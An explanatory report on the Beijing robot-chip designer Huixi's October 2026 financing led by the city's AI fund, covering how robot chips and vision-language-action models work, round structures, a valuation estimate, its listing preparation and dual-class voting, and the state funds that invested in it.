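# Huixi's October 2026 financing: a Chinese robot chipmaker backed by Beijing's AI fund

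## What a robot chip does and how Chinese start-ups are financed

On 22 October 2026 Huixi, a Beijing company that designs processors for robots, announced that it had closed two funding rounds, a Pre-Series B-plus and a Series B, with the municipal Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund as lead investor. Huixi will spend the money on a new generation of chips and faster deliveries, according to TechNode's *Robot chipmaker Huixi completes Series B financing led by Beijing AI fund* (2026). The company says its equity financing for the year totals more than RMB 2.5 billion (about USD 370 million).

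Huixi's customers work in embodied AI, which is AI that perceives and acts through a physical machine such as a robot. Some writers prefer the broader term "physical AI", which in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) also covers factories, infrastructure and automated laboratories.

### From camera image to moving arm

Many times a second, a robot's computer reads the cameras and the sensors that measure the angle of each joint, works out a movement, and sends commands to the motors. Engineers used to write separate programs for recognising objects, planning a path and following it. Newer robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA) for much of this work. A VLA is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. In the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the input at time t also includes the current state of the joints, and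 the output is a list of H future actions, a(t) to a(t+H−1), which roboticists call an action chunk.

Suppose a robot is told to "pick up the tablet computer". *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives timings for each stage of RhinoVLA, Huixi's own VLA, running on the company's R1 chip. Three cameras, one on the head and one at each wrist, each take a picture. A vision encoder condenses each picture into 64 tokens, bundles of numbers that the rest of the network can process, and takes 24.31 milliseconds for all three pictures. A language model with 2.13 billion parameters then relates the words of the instruction to the contents of the pictures, in 20.78 ms. A smaller network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them over repeated passes into 30 future settings for the arms and grippers, in 36.71 ms. Each setting consists of an angle for every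 arm joint and a value between 0 (open) and 1 (closed) for each gripper. With 3.74 ms of overhead, the whole process takes 85.54 ms, so the chip can complete it 11.69 times a second.

The VLA's output is a list of targets, called a chunk, which a small controller at each joint, the servo, turns into motor current. Servos need a new target at least 50 times a second, or every 20 ms, while a VLA typically takes 50 to 300 ms for one pass, as *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) explains. The robot therefore works through one chunk while the computer prepares the next. If someone nudges the tablet in the middle of a chunk, the servos keep moving the arm along the old path. And because the computer bases each new chunk on a picture that is already out of date, the new chunk may not join smoothly onto the old one, so the software has to blend the two.

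Many robots split the work further. According to *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), Nvidia's GR00T N1 has a reasoning module that runs 10 times a second and feeds an action module that produces 120 targets a second. A conventional whole-body controller then follows those targets. Nvidia considers minimal latency critical for motor control but accepts longer processing times for planning and conversation.

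Factory work can be less tidy than the VLA diagram suggests. In June 2026, 朱 watched Genie G2 robots, made by the Shanghai company AgiBot, move tablets from a production line into test machines at a plant in Nanchang (*从跳舞打拳到进厂干活*, 2026). Printed QR codes and a low-resolution camera near the gripper gave the robot a rough position, and a force sensor guided the last part of the grasp. The robot relied on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to set the tablet down. If the forces were wrong, it lifted the tablet and tried again. A chip for such a robot has to run both learned and conventional programs.

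### What the chip contains, and what TOPS leaves out

Robot makers usually buy this computing power as a system-on-chip (SoC), one chip that combines general processors, an AI accelerator and the circuits that connect sensors and memory. *ME-VLM* (2026) describes one from the carmaker Li Auto with 24 Arm processor cores that run the application, a neural processing unit that does most of the AI arithmetic, and a memory system that supports up to 64 GB. A module is a small board that carries the SoC and its memory and plugs into a larger board with connectors, power and cooling. The finished box, which houses the main chip and runs perception and control, is called a domain controller, a term from the car industry.

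Sellers advertise these chips in TOPS, trillions of arithmetic operations per second. This figure is a theoretical peak and means little without the number format. INT8 stores each number as an 8-bit integer with 256 possible values, while FP4 stores a floating-point number in 4 bits, with 16 possible patterns. Using fewer bits allows more operations per second and takes less storage, but reduces precision. RhinoVLA's roughly 2.5 billion parameters would take up about 5 GB at 16 bits each, 2.5 GB in INT8 and 1.3 GB at 4 bits, not counting some bookkeeping data.

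The number format alone can change a chip's headline speed several times over. Nvidia rates its Jetson Thor robot module at 2,070 trillion operations per second in FP4, assuming the chip can skip a share of the zeros in the data. Without that assumption, the figure for the same chip is 1,035. It falls to 517 in the 8-bit format FP8 and 258 at 16 bits, according to the specifications in *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026).

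The precision a chip must use depends on how much rounding the model can tolerate. *ME-VLM* stored the weights (the model's learned parameters) in 4 bits and the activations (the intermediate results) in 8, and lost less than 1% of performance on its benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues put both the weights and activations of their VLA into 8 bits, the robot's success rate fell noticeably. They went back to 16-bit activations, so the chip does the main multiplications at 16 bits. The R1's advertised 500 TOPS is for 8-bit integers (INT8), so Huixi's own model does not run at that rate during its main multiplications.

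Memory is the larger problem. Before a chip can multiply by a weight it must fetch that weight, and each step of the calculation takes at least

time = max(operations ÷ peak compute rate, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth).

Memory bandwidth limits the action expert most, because each refinement pass rereads all of the expert's weights to process only a few dozen tokens. RhinoVLA's action expert has about 0.4 GB of weights in INT8. At the R1's bandwidth of roughly 200 GB per second, reading them once takes 2 ms, and doubling the chip's TOPS would not shorten that. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern on Thor. The refinement steps of two optimised models performed 20 to 150 operations per byte of weights, but the chip needs about 1,900 in FP8 to keep its arithmetic units busy.

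So a chip with a higher peak can be slower. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) applied the formula to one VLA on two Nvidia products. The theoretical minimum time was 340 ms on Thor, which has a peak of 250 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 273 GB/s of bandwidth. It was 108 ms on the RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card with a lower peak of 210 trillion but 1,792 GB/s of bandwidth. The measured time on the RTX 5090 was 225 ms, about twice the calculated minimum. According to Nvidia's own figures, Thor has up to 7.5 times the computing power of its predecessor, Orin, but runs the VLA GR00T N1.5 only 2.74 times as fast.

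The model and its software matter at least as much as the chip. Xu and colleagues timed 18 openly available VLAs on a single Thor, and one pass took between 77 ms and 6.3 seconds. The number of parameters explained only 9% of the variation. The time depended instead on how many sequential steps a model needed to produce its actions; the slowest wrote them out as text, 208 tokens at a time. Better compilation, a specialised runtime and lower precision cut the time for one model, π0.5, from 318 ms to 44 ms on the same hardware.

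A robot can take longer to react than its computer takes to complete one pass. If the tablet slips just after the cameras have taken their pictures, the computer has to finish the current pass and then complete another with new pictures. With RhinoVLA on the R1, this takes up to about 171 ms, provided the robot immediately drops the rest of its old chunk. A robot that carries out a full chunk of 50 actions at 20 a second will not respond to a new picture for two and a half seconds. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nvidia's research arm, calls 10 passes a second acceptable because ordinary cameras deliver 24 to 60 frames a second. Huixi also aims for 10, which is a sensible convention, though nobody derived it from what a particular job demands.

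### Rounds, lead investors and valuations

Chip start-ups spend years paying for design work before they have much to sell, and they usually raise the money by selling newly issued shares. Each sale is called a financing round. The early rounds are called "angel" or "seed" rounds. Series A usually follows once the company has a product or a convincing prototype, and Series B when it needs money to manufacture and sell in quantity. No law defines these letters, so each company chooses its own.

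This is why rounds have labels such as "Pre-B-plus". A Pre-B round falls between Series A and a full Series B, and "plus" marks an extension, in which more investors join weeks or months later. The humanoid maker Noetix Robotics raised 300 million yuan in a pre-Series B in October 2025 and announced its Series B the following March, according to Caixin's *Noetix Robotics Raises Nearly 1 Billion Yuan After Spring Festival Gala Skit* (2026). AI² Robotics completed 12 rounds in a year, according to Robotics 24/7's *AI² Robotics raises over $140M in Series B round*. X Square Robot (2026) announced four rounds at once.

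Outsiders also sometimes label the rounds differently, so a label is a weak guide to how mature a company is. 杨 (2026), in *芯片企业辉羲智能宣布完成Pre-B+轮及B轮融资*, lists an angel round for Huixi in December 2022, a Series A in September 2024 and a Pre-B in February 2026. 芯东西's *雷军投的北京机器人芯片企业，启动IPO* (2026) lists angel, angel-plus, "strategic" and Pre-B rounds, in that order, with no Series A.

The pre-money valuation is what the investors and the company agree the business is worth before the new cash arrives, and adding the cash gives the post-money valuation. For example, a hypothetical company with 80 million shares and a pre-money valuation of RMB 4 billion is worth RMB 50 a share. If investors put in RMB 1 billion, they receive 20 million new shares. The company then has 100 million shares and a post-money valuation of RMB 5 billion, and the new investors own 20% of it. A founder with 24 million shares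 goes from 30% to 24% without selling any, which is called dilution. An earlier investor with 10% would have to buy 2 million of the new shares, for RMB 100 million, to stay at 10%. This is one reason existing shareholders often invest in new rounds.

Working out how much of a company investors bought therefore requires the valuation as well as the sum raised, such as Huixi's RMB 2.5 billion. Both figures are public for AI² Robotics. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the company raised more than RMB 1 billion at a post-money valuation above RMB 10 billion, so the new shares made up roughly a tenth of the company.

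A start-up that expects its valuation to rise has good reason to raise only what it needs now and raise more soon afterwards in a round with a new name. Galaxea AI, another robot start-up, raised 1 billion yuan in February 2026 at a valuation of 10 billion, according to Caixin's *Galaxea AI Raises $144 Million as China’s Robot Investment Frenzy Mounts* (2026). Its valuation had passed 20 billion by mid-July, according to Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026). Raising 1 billion yuan then would have meant selling about 5% of the company instead of 10%.

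The lead investor in a financing round negotiates the price and terms with the company and examines its books. It usually invests the largest sum, but not always, so "led by" doesn't indicate how much it invested. Other investors then join on much the same terms. Two funds can lead a round together, as the Shanghai IC Fund and Pudong Venture Capital did in the Series B of the processor designer CIX Technology, according to Jon Peddie Research's *CIX Technology has nearly RMB 1 billion riding on the agent CPU*.

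In China, a government investment fund often leads the financing round. Such a fund invests public money in companies, usually through a professional manager. It has industrial policy aims as well as financial ones, so it may favour a particular technology, or firms that build in the city that supplied the money. Unlike a subsidy, the investment gives the fund shares in the company. The fund can make a profit or lose what it invested, and its investment dilutes the other owners as a private investor's would. Private and public investors commonly take part in the same round.

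Both kinds of investor need a way to sell their shares, usually through a stock-market listing. Yicai counted ten robotics-related companies that listed in Hong Kong in the first half of 2026 and 16 more that had filed to list there, while four robot makers had entered the listing process in mainland China.

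## The October 2026 financing and the listing filing

### Ten new investors and eleven old ones

On 22 October, Huixi named 21 investors in its Pre-B-plus and Series B rounds combined, ten of them new and eleven existing shareholders. 杨 and 芯东西 list the names in the same order and in nearly the same words, so both almost certainly used the same company press release, and Huixi is the only source for the figures.

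Three of the newcomers are clearly government funds: the Beijing AI fund (which led the round), the Beijing Robotics Industry Development Investment Fund, and the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. The other seven are Hidden Hill Capital, Loyal Valley Capital, Jinpu Investment, Jiantou Investment, Huatai Baoli, Huimu Yuanlun and the Shanghe Momentum Fund, some of which may also manage public money. The national fund is listed last among the newcomers, behind several much less prominent firms. This could be because it invested little or signed late, or the order may have no significance.

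The best-known returning investor is Shunwei Capital, the venture firm of Xiaomi's founder Lei Jun. The others are Genesis Capital, Cathay Capital, Bohua, Guoqi Investment, Langmafeng Venture Capital, Shengyi Capital, Xinglian Capital, Zhuoyuan Asia Capital, the games company 37 Interactive Entertainment, and SenseTime Guoxiang Capital, which has ties to the AI company SenseTime. These shareholders have followed Huixi for longer than the new investors, so their decision to invest again is some evidence in its favor. The evidence would be stronger if the amounts were public, since a shareholder can put in a token sum and still appear in the list.

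Huixi intends to spend the money on new chips, faster deliveries and "ecosystem building", which probably includes the alliance it has started with robot makers, model developers and sensor suppliers. The chips are the priority, but the company gave no budget for any of the three uses.

The reports of the announcement don't give a valuation, any single investor's contribution, or the amount raised in either round or in both together. The only figure is RMB 2.5 billion for all of 2026, which includes a round that Huixi closed in February. Using that figure for the October financing would overstate the amount raised by almost half.

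### The February round and the missing RMB 1.7 billion

The February Pre-B round raised more than RMB 800 million. According to 芯东西, the investors included two government-backed funds, the Liangxi digital fund of funds and the Jingguorui fund, as well as several robot companies, corporate venture arms and existing shareholders. 杨 lists Beijing's state-owned capital manager instead of Jingguorui, but this is probably the same investment listed under the fund's parent.

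The robot companies among the investors are notable because firms like them buy Huixi's chips. 芯东西, citing the company database Qichacha, names AgiBot and Galbot, along with the machinery maker Dongfang Precision. 杨 calls AgiBot's purchase a strategic investment, which usually means the investor wants a business relationship as well as a return. AgiBot already uses Huixi's computing platform in the Genie G2.

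*雷军投的机器人芯片企业辉羲智能，要IPO了* (王, 2026) puts the October Series B at RMB 1.7 billion. Neither 杨 nor 芯东西 gives this figure, which is exactly the year's RMB 2.5 billion minus February's RMB 0.8 billion. 王 also never mentions the Pre-B-plus round. Most likely, someone did the subtraction and labelled the result "Series B". If so, RMB 1.7 billion is the total for both October rounds, and the Series B alone was smaller.

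The October figure is also approximate, because Huixi said "more than" for both the February amount and the year's total. October's share would be 1.63 billion if February brought in 880 million and the year's total was 2.51 billion, or 1.78 billion if those amounts were 810 million and 2.59 billion.

### An estimate of the valuation

Huixi's largest shareholder is Hefei Yinxi, the founder's holding vehicle, which is a limited partnership. Its stake is 18.4280% in the listing papers, but 王 found it still listed at 23.8255% on Tianyancha, an app that displays data from China's company register. 王 says the figures differ because Huixi signed the listing papers on the day it announced the financing, before all the share changes had reached the register.

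The gap between the two percentages allows a rough valuation. Suppose Hefei Yinxi neither bought nor sold any shares, so that dilution alone explains the fall. The new shares then make up

1 − (18.4280 ÷ 23.8255) = 22.7% of the enlarged company.

If investors paid RMB 1.7 billion for that 22.7%, the whole company was worth

RMB 1.7 billion ÷ 0.227 = about RMB 7.5 billion post-money,

or RMB 5.8 billion before the new cash. The looser range for October's money, 1.63 to 1.78 billion, gives RMB 7.2 to 7.9 billion.

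芯东西 gives Huixi's registered capital as RMB 42.53 million. If that includes the October shares and each share has the usual par value of one yuan, Huixi has 42.53 million shares, of which Hefei Yinxi holds 7.84 million. There were 32.9 million before October, so investors bought about 9.6 million new shares at roughly RMB 176 each. A prospectus would normally list past share issues and their prices, so outsiders will eventually be able to check this figure.

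Several things could throw the estimate off, and they pull in different directions.

The register may already have included the Pre-B-plus shares, since that round could have closed at any time after February. If Huixi had registered those shares by October, only the Series B money paid for the 22.7%. If the Pre-B-plus round raised RMB 500 million, for instance, the remaining RMB 1.2 billion would imply a valuation of only RMB 5.3 billion.

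Late registration could also have the opposite effect. If February's shares were missing from the register too, the 22.7% would cover all RMB 2.5 billion raised in the year, and the same division would give about RMB 11 billion. This is unlikely, at least for the whole round, because AgiBot became a shareholder in February and 王 lists it with a registered stake. But the Beijing AI fund is absent from 王's list of holders, which fits a register that predates October.

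Hefei Yinxi may also have sold some of its shares or passed them to another vehicle, such as one for employees, which would have lowered its percentage without bringing new money into the company. The valuation estimate is quite sensitive to this. If Hefei Yinxi had first given up 1% of the old company, the new shares would be 19.3% of the total instead of 22.7%, and the estimate would rise to RMB 8.8 billion. Issuing cheap new shares to employees would also raise the estimate. If some of the October investors bought old shares from earlier investors, less money went into new shares and the estimate would fall.

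So RMB 7.5 billion is the central figure, and anything from about 5 to 9 billion would be unsurprising.

### Who owns Huixi

王's article gives stakes for ten holders. The second column below shows the shareholder register in late October. The third multiplies each stake by 0.773, the factor by which Hefei Yinxi's stake shrank, to show what each holder would have left if it bought nothing in October.

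| Shareholder | Register | After October, with no purchase | In the October investor list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hefei Yinxi (founder's vehicle) | 23.83% | 18.43% (listing papers) | No |
| Yizhuang State Investment | 11.03% | 8.5% | No |
| Genesis Capital | 7.79% | 6.0% | Yes |
| Xinglian Capital | 3.16% | 2.4% | Yes |
| Turing Asset Management | 3.10% | 2.4% | No |
| Jingwei Hirain | 2.99% | 2.3% | No |
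| Xiaomi | 2.79% | 2.2% | No |
| SenseTime Guoxiang Capital | 1.28% | 1.0% | Yes |
| SenseTime | 1.20% | 0.9% | No |
| AgiBot | 0.07% | 0.06% | No |

The three holders with a "yes" bought more, so they own more than the third column shows. The remaining 43% or so of the registered shares belong to investors for whom 王 gives no figure.

Yizhuang State Investment, the largest outside shareholder, belongs to the development zone in southern Beijing where Huixi has its headquarters. Neither it nor Xiaomi appears among the October buyers, although Shunwei, Lei Jun's other vehicle, does.

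At the estimated pre-money value of RMB 5.8 billion, AgiBot's 0.0744% stake is worth about RMB 4.3 million, or roughly half a per cent of the sum that Huixi raised in February. Unless AgiBot owns more through some other fund, the "strategic" investment gives it no real say in Huixi and little to lose if the chips disappoint. The stake is therefore weak evidence of AgiBot's commitment, and orders for Huixi's chips would be much better evidence.

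### From tutoring to a listing

On 28 October, six days after the financing announcement, Huixi took the first formal step towards a public listing by registering for listing tutoring with the securities regulator's Beijing bureau. CITIC Securities is its tutor. National Business Daily (2026) reported the entry on the regulator's website in *辉羲科技启动IPO辅导*. Companies must complete this preparation under a securities firm before applying to list shares in mainland China. The papers carry the date of the financing announcement, so Huixi must have planned the listing while it was still negotiating with investors. The October buyers almost certainly knew that they were buying shortly before an application.

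The China Securities Regulatory Commission sets separate rules for tutoring in its *首次公开发行股票并上市辅导监管规定*. The commission's notice *中国证券监督管理委员会公告〔2024〕2号* (2024) put a new version into force on 15 March 2024, but the time limits given here come from the earlier text.

The tutoring period starts on the day of registration and should normally last at least three months, so Huixi cannot expect to finish before 28 January 2027. CITIC has to bring the company's governance, accounting and internal controls up to the standard of a listed company. It must also teach securities law to the directors, the senior managers, the controlling owner and every shareholder with 5% or more. If such a shareholder is a company or a fund, its legal representative takes the lessons, which at Huixi should include the heads of Yizhuang State Investment and Genesis Capital. The Beijing bureau may test everyone who takes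 the lessons.

As the tutor, CITIC must file a progress report within 15 days of the end of each quarter. The first is due by 15 January 2027, so the lack of public news since October isn't evidence about the listing's progress. If CITIC misses more than two reports, the regulator treats the registration as withdrawn.

When the tutoring is complete, CITIC gives the Beijing bureau a report on it, audited accounts for the last three years and the latest part-year, and a draft prospectus that has passed CITIC's internal review. The bureau has 20 working days to sign off, not counting time for corrections. It judges whether CITIC did its job. Under the tutoring rules, the sign-off expressly does not settle whether the company qualifies for a listing. The sign-off is valid for 12 months, and a company that has not applied by then must start again.

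The stock exchange carries out the main review after that. PwC's *聚焦中国资本市场深化改革与高质量发展* (2026) describes the procedure as of 30 June 2026. The exchange decides within five working days whether to accept the application, and sends its first written questions within 20 working days of accepting it. It can send further questions within ten working days of each reply. A listing committee then considers the case, and if the exchange approves, the securities regulator has 20 working days to register the offering or refuse it. The exchange and the regulator have three months between them, and the company and its advisers have another three for their replies. The company has a year to sell the shares if it is approved, and must wait six months before applying again if it is refused.

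If Huixi started each stage on the earliest possible date and everyone then used the full time allowed, a decision would come around September 2027. Many things could delay it, including an inspection. One applicant in five is randomly selected for inspection, and inspectors have a month to arrive and two months to finish. The accounts in a prospectus also expire six months after their closing date, or nine with an extension, so a slow application needs a new set.

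Investors in Chinese start-ups often obtain a right to sell their shares back if the company misses a target, such as listing by a certain date. According to PwC, a company must in principle cancel such agreements before it applies to list if they could change who controls it, depend on its market value, or seriously threaten its business or other investors. Until the agreements end, the company may have to record the money as a financial liability instead of equity. It is not public whether Huixi's investors have such rights. If they do, part of the RMB 2.5 billion Huixi raised this year could appear in the prospectus as a liability.

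The STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, offers another route that would keep much of this private for a while. It lets some firms that work on key technologies go through the questions in private first if they show that early disclosure of their technology or listing plans could seriously harm them. A chip designer could plausibly make that case for its technology, though Huixi's plan to list is already public.

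### 18% of the shares and 69% of the votes

The listing papers also show that Hefei Yinxi controls Huixi with less than a fifth of the shares. It has 18.4280% of the equity and 68.7694% of the votes, because its shares carry special voting rights. If each of them has v votes and every other share has one, then

18.428v ÷ (18.428v + 81.572) = 0.687694,

and v comes to about 9.7. That is an odd number to write into a company's articles. Ten votes a share would give Hefei Yinxi 69.3%, slightly more than the papers show. One arrangement that fits is ten votes on about 97% of its shares and one vote on the rest. Ten is also the most that the listing rules allow, and every special share must carry the same number.

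The rules that PwC summarises limit such shares to directors who have contributed greatly to the company's growth and who stay on the board after the listing, or to vehicles that those directors control. Xu Ningyi, Huixi's founder, chairman and chief executive, is the obvious candidate. Holders of these shares must together own at least 10% of the company. Apart from the votes, all shares have equal rights, so Hefei Yinxi receives only 18.4% of any dividend.

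A company can introduce the arrangement only before it lists, and only with two-thirds of the votes at a shareholders' meeting. Hefei Yinxi could not have reached two-thirds alone with about 24% of the shares at one vote each, so other investors must have agreed to let it outvote them. The state funds that invested in October bought on the same terms. State investors can influence Huixi through contracts, board seats or the promise of further support, but on these figures they can't win an ordinary shareholder vote against the founder's vehicle.

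A listing would dilute this control only a little. A company of Huixi's size has to offer at least 25% of its enlarged share capital to the public. If Huixi issued exactly that much in ordinary shares, Hefei Yinxi's equity would drop to 13.8% and its votes to 61%.

中国证券报 (2026) counted 611 companies listed on the STAR Market on 21 July, ten of which had special voting structures. The board had admitted 63 unprofitable applicants.

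### The price of keeping control

Reports on the filing don't give Huixi's revenue or profit, or name the board it has chosen. Huixi is very probably losing money, since it is a young chip company with a new product to develop. If so, it can't currently list on the main board, where companies with unequal voting rights must be profitable. The STAR Market is the natural choice because it favours semiconductor and AI companies, and most of its entry standards don't require a profit.

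The table gives the current thresholds from PwC's guide. An applicant has to meet one row.

| STAR Market standard | Expected market value | Revenue, latest year | Other main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RMB 1bn | None, or RMB 100m | Two profitable years with RMB 50m in total, or one profitable year with the RMB 100m revenue |
| 2 | RMB 1.5bn | RMB 200m | R&D at least 15% of three years' revenue |
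| 3 | RMB 2bn | RMB 300m | RMB 100m of operating cash flow over three years |
| 4 | RMB 3bn | RMB 300m | None |
| 5 | RMB 4bn | None | Strong technology in an approved field |
| Unequal votes, first option | RMB 10bn | None | None |
| Unequal votes, second option | RMB 5bn | RMB 500m | None |

Companies with special voting shares use the last two rows. An older edition of the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *上海证券交易所科创板股票上市规则* also covers them in a separate clause from the five standards for other companies. The founder's control through these shares makes it harder for Huixi to list. With ordinary shares, Huixi could list with a market value of RMB 3 billion and revenue of RMB 300 million, or with RMB 1.5 billion and RMB 200 million if it spends enough on research. With its present structure, it needs revenue of RMB 500 million or a market value of RMB 10 billion.

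The estimate of RMB 7.5 billion is below the required RMB 10 billion, but the exchange counts market value after the offering, including the new shares. If the public paid the same price per share as the October investors and Huixi sold the minimum 25%, the offering would raise RMB 2.5 billion and the company would be worth 7.5 ÷ 0.75 = RMB 10 billion, exactly the minimum. The estimate is rough, so Huixi might pass comfortably or miss by billions.

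The size of the offering also matters. The minimum drops to 10% for companies with share capital above RMB 400 million, which Huixi could pass by converting reserves into shares and increasing its share count about tenfold. At the October price, a 10% offering would value the company at only RMB 8.3 billion, so it would need either a share price about 20% higher or the RMB 500 million of revenue.

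Recent policy is of limited help to Huixi. In June, 昝 (2026) reported in *深化资本市场改革 以制度包容赋能新质生产力发展* that the regulator was extending the fifth standard, which requires no revenue, to developers of large AI models, and that it also wanted to support embodied AI companies on the STAR Market. But Huixi mainly sells chips, and in any case it has to use the standards in the last two rows while it keeps its special voting shares.

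The STAR Market also tests whether an applicant is a genuine technology company. Over three years, the applicant must have spent at least 5% of its revenue, or RMB 80 million in total, on R&D. At least 10% of its staff must work in research, and it needs at least seven invention patents that it uses in its main business. Its revenue must have grown by 25% a year over three years or reached RMB 300 million in the latest year. 王 dates volume deliveries of Huixi's robot computing platform to October 2025, so the growth requirement should be easier to meet than the revenue one because Huixi is starting from a low base. Companies that miss one of these requirements may qualify for an exception, for example if their products replace imports of key components or they hold at least 50 relevant patents.

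An applicant that is still losing money must explain why in its prospectus, set out what it would take to break even, and disclose any special limits on share sales by its controlling owner and managers. After listing, it joins a separate "growth tier". It leaves that tier after two consecutive profitable years with total profit of at least RMB 50 million, or after one profitable year with revenue of RMB 100 million.

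PwC's guide also points to two matters that the reviewers are likely to raise with Huixi. If one customer brings in more than half of a company's revenue or gross profit, they generally regard the company as heavily dependent on that customer and ask how stable the relationship is. A STAR Market applicant must also have had no major adverse change in its main business for two years. Huixi started out in cars and began to present itself as a robot-computing company in 2025. If it applied in spring 2027, at least part of that change would fall within the two years, and Huixi would have to persuade the exchange that the change was not adverse.

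## The Beijing AI fund and the other state investors

### One of eight city funds

The Beijing city government set up the Beijing AI fund in January 2024, along with funds for robotics, pharmaceuticals and the information industry. The city aimed to raise RMB 10 billion for the AI fund, starting with RMB 4 billion, China Daily reported that year.

The four are among eight funds the city has created since 2023, with a combined RMB 100 billion for AI, advanced manufacturing, new materials and other fields, according to the Beijing Investment Promotion Bureau's *Beijing Demonstrates Investment Opportunities at “Beijing Day” During CIFTIS* (2025). Fundable's database entry *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund* lists the AI fund's own target as RMB 100 billion, ten times the correct figure, perhaps by confusing it with this total.

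In February 2025 a city official, Su Guobin, announced up to RMB 100 billion for AI and robotics, with a term of up to 15 years, according to Yicai's *Beijing to Invest up to USD13.7 Billion in AI and Robotics Startups*. This was probably the same programme, since the totals match. Its stated aim was to steer private capital into research on key technologies and into projects that turn the results into products. If the 15-year term applies to the AI fund, the fund could hold its Huixi shares until about 2039.

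According to Fundable, the AI fund buys shares in companies directly and focuses on AI chips, training data and related software. Huixi fits that description well. It is less clear who manages the fund. The Beijing Investment Promotion Bureau reported that the managers of all eight funds met companies at a trade fair in September 2025, but it didn't name the managers.

The eight funds had invested RMB 21.3 billion by August 2025. The bureau credited them with drawing in another RMB 86.7 billion of "social capital", or about four yuan for each yuan they invested. That ratio doesn't show how much private investors contributed, because in Chinese policy "social capital" covers all money from outside the government budget, including money from state-owned companies and state banks. Translators at Georgetown University explain the term in their English edition of guidance from the General Office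 of the State Council (2025), the central government's executive office. Some of the other investors would also have invested without the funds.

Fundable counts 16 investments by the AI fund, seven of them as lead investor. StartupIntros, another commercial database, lists two from February 2026 on its page *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund*: a USD 86.4 million round for Shengshu Technology, which develops video-generation models, and a USD 100.9 million round for the Humanoid Robot Innovation Center. Such databases contain errors, including Fundable's figure for the fund's size. Xinglian Capital was a lead investor in Shengshu, and Beijing E-Town International, the English name of Yizhuang State Investment, joined the robot centre's round. Both already owned shares in Huixi. The AI fund therefore knew existing shareholders whom it could ask about the company, although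 they stood to gain from a higher share price.

The amount the fund invested in Huixi is undisclosed, but its record allows a rough guess. If its 16 investments had used up exactly the first RMB 4 billion, they would average RMB 250 million each. That would buy about 3% of Huixi at the estimated valuation of RMB 7.5 billion. The fund may have invested much more, since it led the financing and may have raised further money by October.

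### The robotics fund, the national fund and Yizhuang

The Beijing Robotics Industry Development Investment Fund also has a target of RMB 10 billion. The city registered it in January 2024 in Huixi's home zone, Yizhuang, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Accelerates Development of Its Humanoid Robotics Industry* (2024). The zone had 110 robotics companies at the time and expected their 2025 output to be RMB 10 billion, the same as the fund's target.

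Beijing set out its plan for this fund in a policy document in August 2023. In the same document, the city offered up to RMB 30 million to consortia developing core robot technologies, including high-performance chips, according to Yicai's *Beijing to Set Up USD1.4 Billion Fund to Advance Robotics Industry* (2023). Huixi was still a car-chip company at the time.

The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund is much larger. It started in January 2025 with RMB 60.06 billion, and one of its two backers was the third phase of the national chip fund, according to Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025). That chip fund, often called the Big Fund, has registered capital of RMB 344 billion. Guozhi Investment, a state-backed firm in Shanghai, manages the AI fund, which concentrates on early-stage projects, according to The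 Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025). In April 2025 zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the news site TMTPost that the fund would follow embodied AI closely and time its investments to the sector's commercial progress. Huixi was a fairly late investment for a fund that concentrates on early-stage projects, because it was at Series B and already delivering a product in volume.

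Yizhuang backed Huixi before these three funds did. In January 2025, its industrial investment arm led a round that 王 calls A1, nine months before Huixi began volume deliveries of its robot platform. At the estimated pre-money valuation of RMB 5.8 billion, Yizhuang State Investment's registered stake of 11.0277% was worth about RMB 640 million. The price Yizhuang paid is not public, so its paper profit is unknown.

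The Jingguorui fund, which 芯东西 lists among February's investors, is also a city fund. Beijing's public bodies have put money into Huixi through at least four vehicles: Yizhuang, Jingguorui, the AI fund and the robotics fund. These don't necessarily act together, but their investments are weaker evidence than those of four unconnected investors would be.

### How a government fund buys and sells

The partnership agreements of such funds are usually private, but the published rules of a smaller Beijing fund for intellectual property (北京市重点产业知识产权运营基金管理办法) are a useful model. Two city departments proposed that fund, and the city government approved it. It is a limited partnership, in which investors supply the money and a general partner manages it. The fund had to register in Beijing and has an eight-year term, with five years to invest and three to sell its investments. A separate city fund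 represents the finance bureau, handles day-to-day supervision of the partnership and reports back.

Governments then choose a manager. The State Council wants them to use market methods and to look for experience and a good record. Fees should normally depend on the money that investors have paid in or the fund has invested, so a manager earns nothing from a large target alone. Managers vary in how independent they are. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical structure in which a government agency is itself the general partner and keeps a veto over investments.

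The manager looks for companies, examines their technology and accounts, negotiates a price and takes the proposal to an investment committee. Some funds then ask the public for objections. In July 2026 the committee of the Beijing Science and Technology Innovation Fund approved an investment and allowed five working days for written objections with evidence, according to a notice that 投资界 (2026) published. That investment was in another fund, and the procedure for buying shares in a company may be different.

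When local governments put money into a fund, they often attach a condition known as *fantou*, a minimum amount that the fund's manager must invest locally. If a city puts in RMB 100 million and sets a ratio of 1.5, the manager must invest RMB 150 million in companies that are in the city or agree to move there. Huixi already has its headquarters in Beijing, so a condition of this kind would require little of it. It may have promised more, such as jobs or a second site, but no such promise is public.

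After buying shares, the fund monitors the company until it can sell them. If the company does not list on a stock exchange, the fund can sell the shares to another company or to a secondary fund, which buys other funds' holdings.

A buy-back clause entitles a fund to its money back if none of this happens in time. Suppose a fund invests RMB 100 million and can demand repayment with 8% simple interest if the company hasn't listed within five years. The company or its founder would then owe the fund RMB 140 million. A chip company that has failed to list is probably already short of cash, so the debt would fall due when it is hard to pay. The clause also makes the fund's investment weaker evidence of confidence in the company, because the fund has protected itself against one of the main ways the investment could fail.

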